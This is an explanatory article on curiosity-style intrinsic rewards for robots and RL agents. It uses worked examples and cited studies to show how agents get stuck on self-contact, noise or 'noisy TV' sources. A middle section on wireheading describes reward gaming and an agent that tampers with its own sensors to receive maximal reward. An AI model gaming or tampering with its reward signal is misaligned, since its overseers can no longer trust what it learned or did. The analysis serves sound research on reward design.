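# Curiosity rewards and self-stimulation in robots: when an agent can pay itself without exploring

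## Intrinsic rewards, bodies, and what counts as degenerate self-stimulation

An intrinsic reward is a reward that a learning agent computes from its own observations, predictions or skills, rather than from success at an outside task. Roboticists use such rewards to get robots and simulated infants to explore without a teacher, for example by rewarding them for meeting a new sensation or for getting better at predicting what their hands will do. But an agent with a body can often get the reward without exploring its surroundings. It can press its own forearm, watch its own fingers, or keep knocking a sensor that gives random readings. This may be the exploration the designer wanted from a young agent, since its body is among the first things it has to learn about, but it becomes a fault when the agent keeps getting the reward after it has stopped learning.

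Intrinsic rewards can help an agent learn when the rewards for its task are rare. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A designer usually writes that reward for one task, and in a game it might be the score. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player moves between rooms and is rewarded only for finding an object, such as a key, or reaching an exit. An agent that moves more or less at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Rewarding it for exploring gives it something to learn from before it finds an object or exit.

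### The learning loop

A robot arm with touch sensors along its forearm, for example, receives a sensation at each moment, made up of joint angles, pressure on the skin and perhaps a camera image. Its policy, a learned rule that links sensations to actions, selects a movement. Its world model, which is also learned, predicts the next sensation from the current one and the chosen movement. After the arm moves, a program compares the actual sensation with the prediction. The program computes the intrinsic reward from that comparison or from some other statistic of the agent's own experience. The world model then changes so that its next prediction in the same situation will be closer, and the policy changes so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent.

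The policy is trained to maximize a long-run total of rewards. Aubret and colleagues give the standard form, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Small rewards can add up to a large total if the agent can repeat them. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step forever totals 10, more than a single immediate reward of 5. An agent's own body is always within reach, so self-contact could supply such a small reward indefinitely.

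The reward often does run out, though, because it depends on what the agent has already learned. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as coming from a fixed function that doesn't depend on the agent's past. An intrinsic reward for surprise changes as the world model improves, so the first press of the forearm may produce a good deal of reward and the hundredth almost none.

A motive can be internal to an agent without being intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate this in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid a parent's punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Only a child who works because they enjoy the mathematics has an intrinsic motive. Drawing on the psychologist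 Daniel Berlyne, Oudeyer and Kaplan then propose a stricter criterion, that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. Searching for surprising situations meets this criterion, but searching for food does not.

Oudeyer and Kaplan treat a robot's experience as a flow of numbers through sensory and motor channels, and their formulas do not depend on what each channel measures. This matters for agents with bodies because the formulas do not distinguish between pressure from the robot's own hand and pressure from a toy. The designer can leave some channels, such as the skin, out of the calculation, but that is a decision about the particular robot.

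The strict criterion also excludes some rewards that roboticists call intrinsic. For example, it excludes a bonus for skin contact itself, because that bonus presupposes that a certain channel is touch and that touch is worth having. The broader sense of "intrinsic" includes any reward computed from the agent's own observations, predictions or skills, so it covers contact bonuses. That sense is more useful here because contact bonuses are an obvious way to end up with a robot that rubs its arm.

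### What the agent can earn reward for

Five quantities account for most of the discussion, and all five appear in Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology.

An agent gets a *novelty reward* for observations that have been rare or absent so far. One formula for this reward is C·(1 − P(e)), where C is a constant and P(e) is the agent's running estimate of the probability of event e, so an event that happens all the time gives almost no reward.

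A *prediction-error reward*, also called surprise, is the distance between the sensation the world model predicted and the actual one. Oudeyer and Kaplan call this "predictive novelty", which can be confusing because rewards for prediction error and novelty can differ. For example, the result of a coin toss stops being novel after a few throws but never becomes predictable.

*Learning progress* is the rate at which prediction error falls or skill rises. The agent can compute it by subtracting its current average error from its earlier average error, if both averages cover the same kind of situation.

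*Empowerment* is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent can send to its own later observations through its actions. Aubret and colleagues describe the action as a signal sent into the environment and the later observation as the signal received. If an agent can move its arm in eight ways, and each movement leads to a reading it can reliably tell from the other seven, its empowerment is 3 bits, even if none of the readings surprises it.

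*Competence* is how reliably the agent reaches a goal it sets itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan measure the distance between the goal and the outcome and use it to define two rewards, one for the goals the agent is worst at and one for the goals it is improving at fastest. They separate competence from prediction because the ability to foresee a result can be only loosely connected to the ability to bring it about. A robot may correctly predict that a block will topple without being able to keep it upright.

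Two less familiar rewards in the same typology can favour behaviour other than exploration. A familiarity reward is highest where the world model's predictions are best. Oudeyer and Kaplan count it as intrinsic but acknowledge that it will typically not push an organism to explore. A robot that maximised it might well keep repeating one well-known touch. A synchronicity reward is high when many sensory channels vary together. When a robot's hand presses its forearm, the pressure readings of both rise at once, so self-contact should earn a high reward. This reward compares signals only with one another and uses no long-term knowledge, so its formula does not make it fade with repetition.

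### Three routes to unearned reward

The first route is contact with the agent's own body. The sensor readings are accurate, and the world model can learn to predict them. How much there is to learn depends on the body. In *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026), researchers replayed a real infant's spontaneous movements on MIMo, a simulated infant body with joints, eyes and 13,833 touch sensors all over. Excluding contact with the floor, touches between body parts activated only some of the sensors. An agent that started from movements like these would still have much of its skin to discover, and it would need other movements to do so.

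An agent can also act to trigger noise. Here too the reading may be accurate, but no amount of data will make it predictable. Researchers call this randomness irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty and distinguish it from reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data would remove. The standard example is the noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations that holds a curious agent's attention. The noise can come from the room or from the robot itself, as with a loose contact in the wrist that sends a signal at random whenever the wrist bends.

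A robot that interferes with its own sensors, for example by covering its camera or pulling out a cable, changes how their readings relate to the world. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a small grid world with one tile where the agent can modify its own sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. This is far more than the agent can earn in the grid without tampering. The reward in this demonstration is part of what the agent perceives, whereas an agent with intrinsic rewards computes its reward from other percepts. Such an agent would gain only from interference that made those percepts look new, surprising or controllable, and the black image from a covered camera soon stops being surprising.

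*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) formally defines interference. A manipulating action affects the agent's observation directly, whatever the state of the world, while an ordinary action affects it only by changing that state. By this criterion, pressing one's own forearm is an ordinary action, because the arm really is in a new position and the skin senses it correctly. Switching on a television that shows static is also ordinary. The loose contact in the wrist is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the wiring counts as part of the world. A workable rule is that an action is interference only if it leaves the sensor changed. Bending the wrist only triggers an existing fault, so it would not count.

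### Where the term wireheading comes from

People often describe a robot stuck on self-stimulation as "wireheading", an idea that goes back to experiments on rats. James Olds was testing a rat with an electrode in its brain, using a hand-held button to give it brief shocks. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the open field where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The word came later from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* for people with a wire to the brain's pleasure centre, and writers on AI adopted it.

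In the later experiments the rats delivered the current themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box with a pedal. When pressing it did nothing, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and at the strongest sites to 7,000. With an electrode at one of the best sites, a rat explored the box after the first shock, found the pedal again, and stopped wandering after two or three presses. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

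How long rats kept stimulating their own brains depended on where the electrode was, a detail that retellings tend to leave out. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going for as long as they physically could. Rats with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, slowed down considerably when Olds moved them from one-hour to 24-hour sessions, which he interpreted as genuine satiation. Both groups performed the same action on the same apparatus, but the current entered the brain's reward system at a different place. Similarly, in an artificial agent, the same touch can become less rewarding or stay as rewarding, depending on the formula that computes the reward.

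AI researchers use "wireheading" for an agent's interference with the process that computes its reward, and they distinguish it from ordinary exploitation of a badly chosen reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the interference "reward tampering" and the exploitation "reward gaming", in which the agent finds unwanted behaviour that the reward function rewards highly. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary exploitation calls for a better-specified reward, and wireheading for a design in which the agent has no control over its reward signal.

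Definitions of wireheading vary, mostly in whether they include tampering with sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, associate wireheading with tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output, and treat tampering with the program's input separately. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, is narrower still and uses the word only for tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Africa and Ting include the whole measurement process, so theirs is the only one of the three definitions under which a robot that covers its own camera is wireheading.

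A robot that rubs its forearm is not a wirehead under any of these definitions. Its sensors are accurate, its reward program runs as written, and the learning algorithm receives the number that the program produces. The same is true of a robot that sits in front of a noisy television. Both are cases of reward gaming, even though they resemble the rat at the pedal, so designers should look for a remedy in the choice of reward.

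### A test for degenerate self-stimulation

As a working definition, *degenerate self-stimulation* is behaviour that keeps earning intrinsic reward through the agent's own body or sensors, no longer improves any model or skill, and displaces the intended exploration. An experimenter can check these three conditions separately. Repetitive self-touch alone is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

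Self-stimulation counts as degenerate only if its reward persists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent which has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". That is true if the reward persists, but if it shrinks with repetition, the agent will move on to other behavior without any intervention. The experimenter can predict this by plotting the average reward per repetition.

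Self-stimulation also has to have stopped producing any improvement before it counts as degenerate. The experimenter can test this by measuring the world model's error on fresh trials and the agent's success at the goals it sets itself. Both measures are needed because a robot may predict perfectly what touching its elbow will feel like while still learning how to reach it. The measurements also have to run long enough to distinguish slow learning from none.

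Finally, the behaviour has to displace the exploration that the designer intended, so someone has to specify what that was. If a robot is meant to explore objects, stroking its wrist meets this condition when it ignores an object to do so, but not when it is waiting for the next one.

*Learning body models* (2022) describes a comparison of several algorithms for intrinsically motivated body exploration, using humanoid robots with pressure-sensitive electronic skin. The researchers showed that a robot can explore its skin efficiently and learn inverse models, which give the movement needed for a chosen result, here a touch at a chosen point. Such a robot might spend all its time touching itself and still count as exploring, because its inverse model is improving and the researchers wanted a map of the skin.

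The robot might instead keep rubbing one spot forever, long after it has learned to predict the pressure and reach the spot at will. It still receives the reward, perhaps because the designer attached a fixed bonus to contact, and it leaves the rest of its skin and everything on the table untouched. This robot meets all three conditions. If the bonus had faded, the rubbing would have been temporary.

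Some self-contact is hard to classify. An infant's arm grows and a robot's skin wears, so occasionally touching a familiar spot again may keep a model accurate that would otherwise go out of date. It seems fair to count that as improvement, since the model is more accurate than it would have been without the touch. How much upkeep a body needs is an empirical question, and the answer limits how quickly a designer should want self-contact to stop.

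### Four options for one arm

We can compare the rewards using the same small example, a robot arm that can rest, press its own forearm, tap a faulty sensor, or push a block. The designer wants the arm to learn about the block. For each option, the table gives the world model's squared prediction error after the arm has tried that option n times. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Option | What the arm senses | Squared prediction error after n trials | Effect of more trials |
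|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | No change | 0 | None, since there is no error to remove |
| Press own forearm | Pressure on its own skin | 0.8^n | Error shrinks quickly |
| Tap a faulty sensor | A signal on half of the taps, at random | 0.25 | None, since the error is irreducible |
| Push a block | Resistance and movement of the block | 0.98^n | Error shrinks slowly |

The forearm and the block both start with an error of 1. Each press of the forearm removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error halves in about three trials. Each push of the block removes only a fiftieth, so halving takes about 34 trials. After twenty trials of each, the forearm's error is about 0.01 and the block's is about 0.67.

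The faulty sensor's figure is 0.25 because its output is random. If a signal counts as 1, silence counts as 0, and the two are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5. That prediction is off by 0.5 every time, so its squared error is always 0.25. The table assumes that the world model predicts 0.5 for this sensor from the start and that the arm learns nothing about the other options from practicing one.

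## Prediction error and novelty: agents that make their own surprises

The simplest way to follow a prediction-error reward is to always choose the option with the largest current error. An arm that does this with the four options above starts with its forearm and the block, which both have an error of 1, and does not tap the faulty sensor, whose error is 0.25. It spends most of these early trials on the block because the block's error falls more slowly. After seven presses of the forearm and 69 pushes of the block, their errors are 0.21 and 0.248, both below the sensor's. From the 77th trial on, the arm taps only the faulty sensor.

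Self-contact therefore took up only seven trials. The noise was the lasting problem, because the agent switched to it while about a quarter of its prediction error for the block remained.

### The part of the error that learning cannot remove

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the prediction-error reward as −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ). Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and φ(x) is a set of features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the observation. The probability p is the one that the world model gave to the features that then occurred, so unlikely outcomes earn more. In their experiments they use a simpler version, the squared distance between the predicted features f(xₜ, aₜ) and the actual ones:

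rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

For any one situation and action, the average of this reward is the sum of a reducible part, the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, and an irreducible part, the variance of the outcome. In the four-option example the forearm's error is all reducible and the faulty sensor's is all variance. (Model disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several world models, is one attempt to reward only the reducible part.)

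A policy that plans ahead would also end up at the sensor. The forearm can give a total reward of at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, however often the arm presses it, and the block can give at most 50. The sensor gives 0.25 per tap without limit, so its total passes 50 after 200 taps.

Pressing the forearm stops producing reward only because the example gives the skin no noise. If the skin's pressure reading varied from press to press with a variance of 0.3, the prediction error would never fall below 0.3, and the arm would press its own forearm forever instead of tapping the sensor. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or missing information can have the same effect without any true randomness. A robot whose world model is too small to predict its own skin could therefore keep pressing it, even if its body behaves with perfect regularity.

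A prediction-error reward for a repeated stimulus is certain to fade only if the stimulus is predictable and the world model can learn it.

### Counting visits

A count bonus doesn't use prediction. The agent counts its visits n(s) to each state s and receives a reward proportional to 1/√n(s). Because the reward depends only on the count, it shrinks with repeated visits even if the state is noisy. If the first visit gives a reward of 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1. The total over N visits to a state grows roughly as 2√N, but each reward is smaller than the last, so any less visited state eventually gives a larger one.

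If a program based the bonus on how often the arm had chosen each of the four options, the arm would rotate among them indefinitely instead of getting stuck on one. It would spend as much time on resting and on tapping the sensor as on pushing the block, because the bonus would not depend on whether there was anything to learn.

This version works only if someone has programmed the arm to count all taps of the sensor as the same event. Normally the program has only the readings. Suppose the faulty part is a patch of ten sensors, each randomly on or off, so that a tap produces one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Pressing the forearm always gives the same reading, so its bonus is down to 0.1 by the hundredth press. After 1,024 taps on the faulty patch, only about 650 of the patterns will have appeared, and each of the others will still earn the full bonus the first time it appears. The patterns will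 average a hundred appearances each only after 102,400 taps.

The bonus for ten sensors eventually fades, but each additional sensor doubles the time this takes. With 200 sensors there are about 10⁶⁰ patterns, and the arm will practically never see one twice. A camera pointed at static has the same effect. Some researchers replace the counts with pseudo-counts, which come from a model of how common similar observations have been, so that a slightly different view of a familiar room no longer counts as new. But Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) say in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that count-based methods and their extensions remain vulnerable to sources of endless variation, such as static.

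### Random network distillation

Random network distillation is a way to reward novelty without keeping counts. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks that both take the current observation x as input. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network ĝ learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent meets. The reward is the remaining difference:

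r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

Neural networks tend to be more accurate on inputs similar to those they have trained on, so the difference is large for unfamiliar observations. The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that second digit fell as the number it had trained on rose.

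The predictor receives an observation and has to match an output that depends only on that observation, so it does not have to foresee anything. A coin toss therefore stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the outputs for both faces. The reward for an identical reading, such as the pressure of a familiar press on the forearm, should also fade if training works properly. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading as a serious drawback because the agent runs out of motivation, but a designer would want it for self-contact. How fast the reward fades is less clear. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a variant with random target outputs, partly so that researchers can analyse how the reward converges.

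Burda and colleagues keep the intrinsic reward on a consistent scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much its long-run totals vary. This doesn't change which behaviour earns the most intrinsic reward, but it may counteract the fading by keeping that reward large relative to the task reward after most of the novelty has gone.

Static is still a problem because each frame is a new input. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) distinguishes between a television that flips among a few preset images, for which a novelty bonus can fade, and one that shows endless new images, which could hold the agent forever. Whether random network distillation has this problem therefore depends on which observations the designer feeds into it.

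*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this directly in a grid of 900 cells. Each of 450 stable cells always shows the agent the same 200-pixel picture, while noisy cells show a new random pattern of on and off pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the stable cells was 7.11 for an agent with a plain prediction-error reward. Predicting 0.5 for each of 200 random binary pixels gives an error of about 7.07, so this agent's model had learned almost nothing. Random network distillation did little better when its input was the picture (6.84) but much better when its input was the cell's position (2.22), which contains no noise. A robot's designer could leave noisy skin sensors out of the input, but then the robot would get no reward for discovering new sensations on its skin.

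In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested random network distillation in a simulated maze of four rooms, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, they added a coordinate that took a new random value at every step. The agent could enter this room but could not influence the value. They compared the distillation agent, which also received a reward for reaching the goal, with a goal-conditioned agent, which moves towards states whose learned representations resemble that of the goal. As the goal-conditioned agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes the representations of those places less similar to the goal's.

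Without noise, the goal-conditioned agent succeeded in 98% of attempts and the distillation agent in 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11% respectively, so neither agent was trapped. But the distillation agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the space into 371 cells, counting different values of the random coordinate as different cells. The distillation agent visited 91% of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36%.

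In another version, the agent could control the extra coordinate but doing so didn't affect the goal, much as a robot can wave its arm in empty air. The distillation agent visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, compared with 40% for the goal-conditioned agent. The distillation reward is meant to encourage visits to new states, and a designer who wanted the robot to learn its full range of movement might prefer the distillation agent.

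### Features that leave out what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues kept the prediction-error reward but changed the features used to measure the error. They describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so an error measured in pixels stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. The researchers argue that good features should represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving.

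To learn such features, they train a network to infer the agent's own actions. The network computes features from two successive observations, and an inverse dynamics model uses both sets to infer which action the agent took in between. The movement of the leaves does not help identify the action, so representing it would not reduce the error in this task. A forward model then predicts the later features from the earlier ones and the action, and its squared error, times a constant, is the reward.

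Researchers still use inverse dynamics, though not always for this purpose. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that the original method trains its features only through the inverse model. The newer work trains its features on both prediction and inverse dynamics, using the inverse task to prevent collapse, in which the features become the same for every observation and prediction becomes trivial.

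The filter can remove too much. In their study of curiosity-driven learning, Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The filter can also let through noise that the agent's own actions trigger. In the four-option example, the faulty sensor gives a signal only when the arm taps it, so the signal is good evidence that the arm has just tapped. The features will probably keep the signal, and the prediction error will remain. They would drop the signal if the sensor fired at random whatever the arm did.

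This limitation matters especially for self-stimulation, because few things reveal an agent's movements as clearly as its own body. Features that identify actions will tend to represent the hand, the skin and a loose contact in the wrist, and omit much of the room.

### Giving the agent a remote control

Burda and colleagues tested agent-triggered noise in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

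They ran this test with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a fixed random network. The television slowed learning drastically in both cases, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. It is hard to tell how large the effect was because the results are learning curves rather than a table of scores. Later accounts have made the effect sound more absolute than the original report did. For example, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, write that the agent learns to switch channels forever. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) draws the safer conclusion that inverse-dynamics features leave an agent vulnerable to noise that depends on its actions. This is probably because a change of picture reveals that the agent has used the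 remote control. To detect the change, the features have to distinguish one picture from another, and the next picture is random.

The same problem appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge* without an added television. In the experiments on random network distillation, the game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical agent that was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. This agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus. Because the randomness affected the agent's own movements, this is a closer parallel to a robot with an unreliable joint than the television is.

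Random network distillation did not eliminate repetitive behaviour in this game either. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so the agent experiences them rarely and they stay novel for longer. This may have been slow learning rather than degenerate self-stimulation, depending on whether the reward per jump was still falling.

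Savinov and colleagues found a similar habit when they tested Pathak's method in mazes whose layout and wall textures changed between episodes. The simulator's standard actions include firing a weapon, and the agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition because firing changed the picture in ways it could not predict. When there was no reward for reaching a goal, it explored less than an agent with no curiosity reward, scoring 72 against 191 on a measure of the area covered.

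Removing the firing action raised the score only to 87, while the agent without curiosity scored 217. In the videos, the curious agent tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. The researchers hypothesize that small movements change the view most near a wall, so the agent can produce large prediction errors without going anywhere. If so, the agent was rewarded for hard-to-predict changes in view that it caused by turning, not for random events. A robot might get the same kind of reward by moving its fingers in front of its camera.

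### Rewarding only places several steps away

Savinov and colleagues' own method rewards the agent only for observations that take some effort to reach. The agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode, and a comparison network estimates whether the agent could get from one observation to another within a few steps (five in the main experiments). The network learns this from pairs of observations in the agent's recorded experience, with pairs close together in time as positive examples and pairs far apart as negative ones.

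At each step, the program compares the current observation with everything in memory and combines the results into a similarity score C between 0 and 1. The reward is α(β − C), where α sets the scale and β was 0.5 in the maze experiments. With that β, the reward is close to +0.5α for an observation far from everything in memory and close to −0.5α for one that is easily reachable. The program stores an observation only if its reward exceeds a threshold. If it stored every observation, each one would be easily reachable from the one stored just before it, and nothing would count as new.

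Changing a channel or firing takes one step, so the resulting picture should earn little reward or even a penalty. In the test without a task reward, the agent with this memory scored 475 for area covered, more than six times the score of the agent with inverse-dynamics features. But the reward for a repeated stimulus fades only within an episode. The program empties the memory when the episode ends, so the same tour of the maze can earn rewards again in the next one.

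The researchers also tested several kinds of noise by covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television picture. In some conditions, an extra action switched the picture to a random one from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. In others, the television showed static, which changed either at every step or only when the agent used the extra action. The table gives average scores over 30 runs in the version of the task where the goal was hardest to find. The agent scored 10 points each time it reached the goal. "Reachability" refers to Savinov and colleagues' method, with the comparison network trained either beforehand or during the task. The agent in the last column received a reward for entering new squares of the map, based on position data the other agents did not have.

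| Television | No curiosity reward | Inverse-dynamics error | Reachability, trained beforehand | Reachability, trained during the task | New map squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| Action switches among 3 images | 6.5 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 20.5 | 35.4 |
| Action switches among 10 images | 8.3 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 35.9 |
| Action switches among 30 images | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 36.3 |
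| Static at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 26.0 | 35.5 |
| Action changes the static | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 35.4 |

Agents with the reachability reward outscored those with the inverse-dynamics reward in every condition, but noise still cut the score of the version that trained during the task by between a third and two thirds. Some of this loss probably has nothing to do with curiosity. The noise covered a quarter of the view, which makes steering harder under any reward, and the agent with the map reward also lost about a third of its score, even though its reward did not depend on the picture.

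Static that the agent triggered lowered scores more than static that changed by itself, at least when the comparison network trained during the task (12.5 against 26.0). The inverse-dynamics agent scored about the same with both kinds (5.7 and 6.0), although its features should in theory have filtered out the static it could not affect. Covering part of the view hurt every agent to some extent, so we can't tell from these scores whether the filter failed or the policy did worse because part of the view was blocked.

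This method would give almost no reward for self-contact after the first few touches of an episode, because almost every touch on a robot's forearm is only a few movements away from every other. That prevents endless rubbing, but it also removes most of the reward for exploring the skin while the robot still has a lot to learn about it. In the four-option example, resting, pressing, tapping and pushing are all one action apart, so pushing the block would be rewarded only if a series of pushes moved it somewhere the arm could not quickly bring it back from.

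The method can still teach a body to move when the reward is based on camera images. Savinov and colleagues put a camera on a simulated four-legged "ant" and covered the floor with randomly textured tiles, because the standard floor gave it nothing new to see. The ant learned to move around and scored 5.0 for area covered, compared with 1.4 for random movement. An ant given a constant reward for each step it survived scored 1.7, because it learned to survive longer without going very far.

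### From the agent's own motion to objects

These failures depend on something that stays unpredictable. An agent can learn to predict much of what it does to its own senses, and then even a plain prediction-error reward can lead it to try something else. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, observed this in a simulated playroom ten metres square. Their agent, a sphere with a camera, could turn, move around, and apply forces to objects that were in view and within two metres. The room contained up to two objects, drawn from a set of 16 shapes.

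The agent's world model learned either to infer the agent's actions from what it saw or to predict the next observation in inverse-dynamics features. A second network, the self-model, predicted the world model's error over the next few steps for each possible action. The agent favoured actions with a high predicted error. The agent had no outside task and no bonus for touching objects.

The agent first learned to predict how its view changed as it moved, and later began to pay attention to objects. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), a companion paper from the same group, reports that the world model's error fell at first, as the model learned the effects of the agent's own motion, and then rose as the agent sought out objects, whose behaviour was harder to predict. The rise was a good sign, because it meant the agent was choosing more difficult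 material to learn from. By the end, the agent was interacting with an object about 60% of the time, while the comparison agents almost never did.

This matches the arm that leaves its forearm after seven presses. An agent can generate sensations by moving itself at any time, but once its world model can predict them, any less predictable sensation available is more rewarding. The result does not show an agent giving up an established habit, though. The companion paper attributes the early fall in error partly to the self-model, which first had to learn which actions led to high errors. The agent may have learned about its own motion because most early actions involved moving, not because it was seeking those sensations. It also had no limbs or skin, and its room contained no deliberate source of noise that could have held its attention.

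Haber and colleagues describe one way such an agent could still get stuck. If it presses an object straight down into the floor, the object does not move however hard the agent presses. The camera images contain no information about the force, so a world model that has to infer the action will keep making errors. A robot that presses its palm against its own chest and relies on a camera would have the same difficulty. Pressure sensors in the palm would make the force observable, so the world model could learn to infer it.

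## Information gain and model disagreement, and agents that can alter their own sensors

The prediction-error reward led the arm to the faulty sensor because it counted randomness as well as ignorance. Information gain counts only ignorance, because it measures how much an agent expects its beliefs to change when it sees the result of an action. A result that the agent already knows to be random does not change its beliefs.

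Suppose the agent has several hypotheses about how its world works and gives each one a probability. Entropy, written H and measured in bits, expresses how uncertain the agent is. If θ is the true hypothesis and o is the next observation, the information gain of an action is

IG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | o)] = H(o) − E[H(o | θ)]

where E is the average over everything the agent considers possible. The first expression is the agent's present uncertainty about the hypotheses, minus the uncertainty it expects to have left afterwards. The second gives the same number in terms of the reading. It is the agent's uncertainty about what the sensor will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. That subtraction takes out the irreducible noise.

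For example, the arm might have two equally likely hypotheses about an unfamiliar sensor: it works and signals at every tap, or it is faulty and signals at half of them. The arm starts with one bit of uncertainty. It expects silence with probability 1/4, and silence would prove the sensor faulty. A signal would lower the chance of a fault to 1/3 and the uncertainty to 0.92 bits. On average 0.69 bits would remain, so the first tap has an information gain of 0.31 bits. After one silent tap, every later tap has a gain of 0, even though the results are still as unpredictable as a coin toss.

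The total expected information gain is also limited to one bit, however many times the arm taps, because the arm starts with only one bit of uncertainty. Prediction error, by contrast, gave it 0.25 per tap indefinitely.

Information gain is hard to calculate for a neural network with a very large number of weights. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier method called VIME, which keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and compares it before and after each update. They say this takes an extremely large amount of computation because the model has to update for every new observation. Most researchers therefore use a substitute that takes less computation.

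### Several models in place of one

Model disagreement can stand in for information gain. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) took the idea from active learning, the study of which examples a learner should ask someone to label. In an older active learning method, several models each predict a label, and the learner asks about the examples on which their predictions differ.

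In their version, five neural networks learn to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement, so that some experiences appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the predictions:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

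Here K is the number of models, fₖ(x, a) is model k's prediction for observation x and action a, and f̄ is the average prediction. The policy learns to maximize this reward, and the models train on the experience it collects.

Where the agent has little data, the models' predictions differ because each model has different starting weights and a different data sample. With more data, the predictions converge. If the outcome is random, they converge on its average, so the reward fades even though the models keep mispredicting individual outcomes.

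If each model estimates the faulty sensor's firing rate from its own n taps, the variance of each estimate is 0.25/n. After 100 taps, the disagreement is 0.0025, while the squared error is still about 0.25. Over 10,000 taps, the arm would collect about 2,500 in reward from squared error but only about 2.4 from disagreement.

On the patch of ten random sensors, disagreement also fades faster than a count bonus, which takes about 100,000 taps. The models only have to learn ten firing rates, so their summed disagreement is 0.025 after 100 taps.

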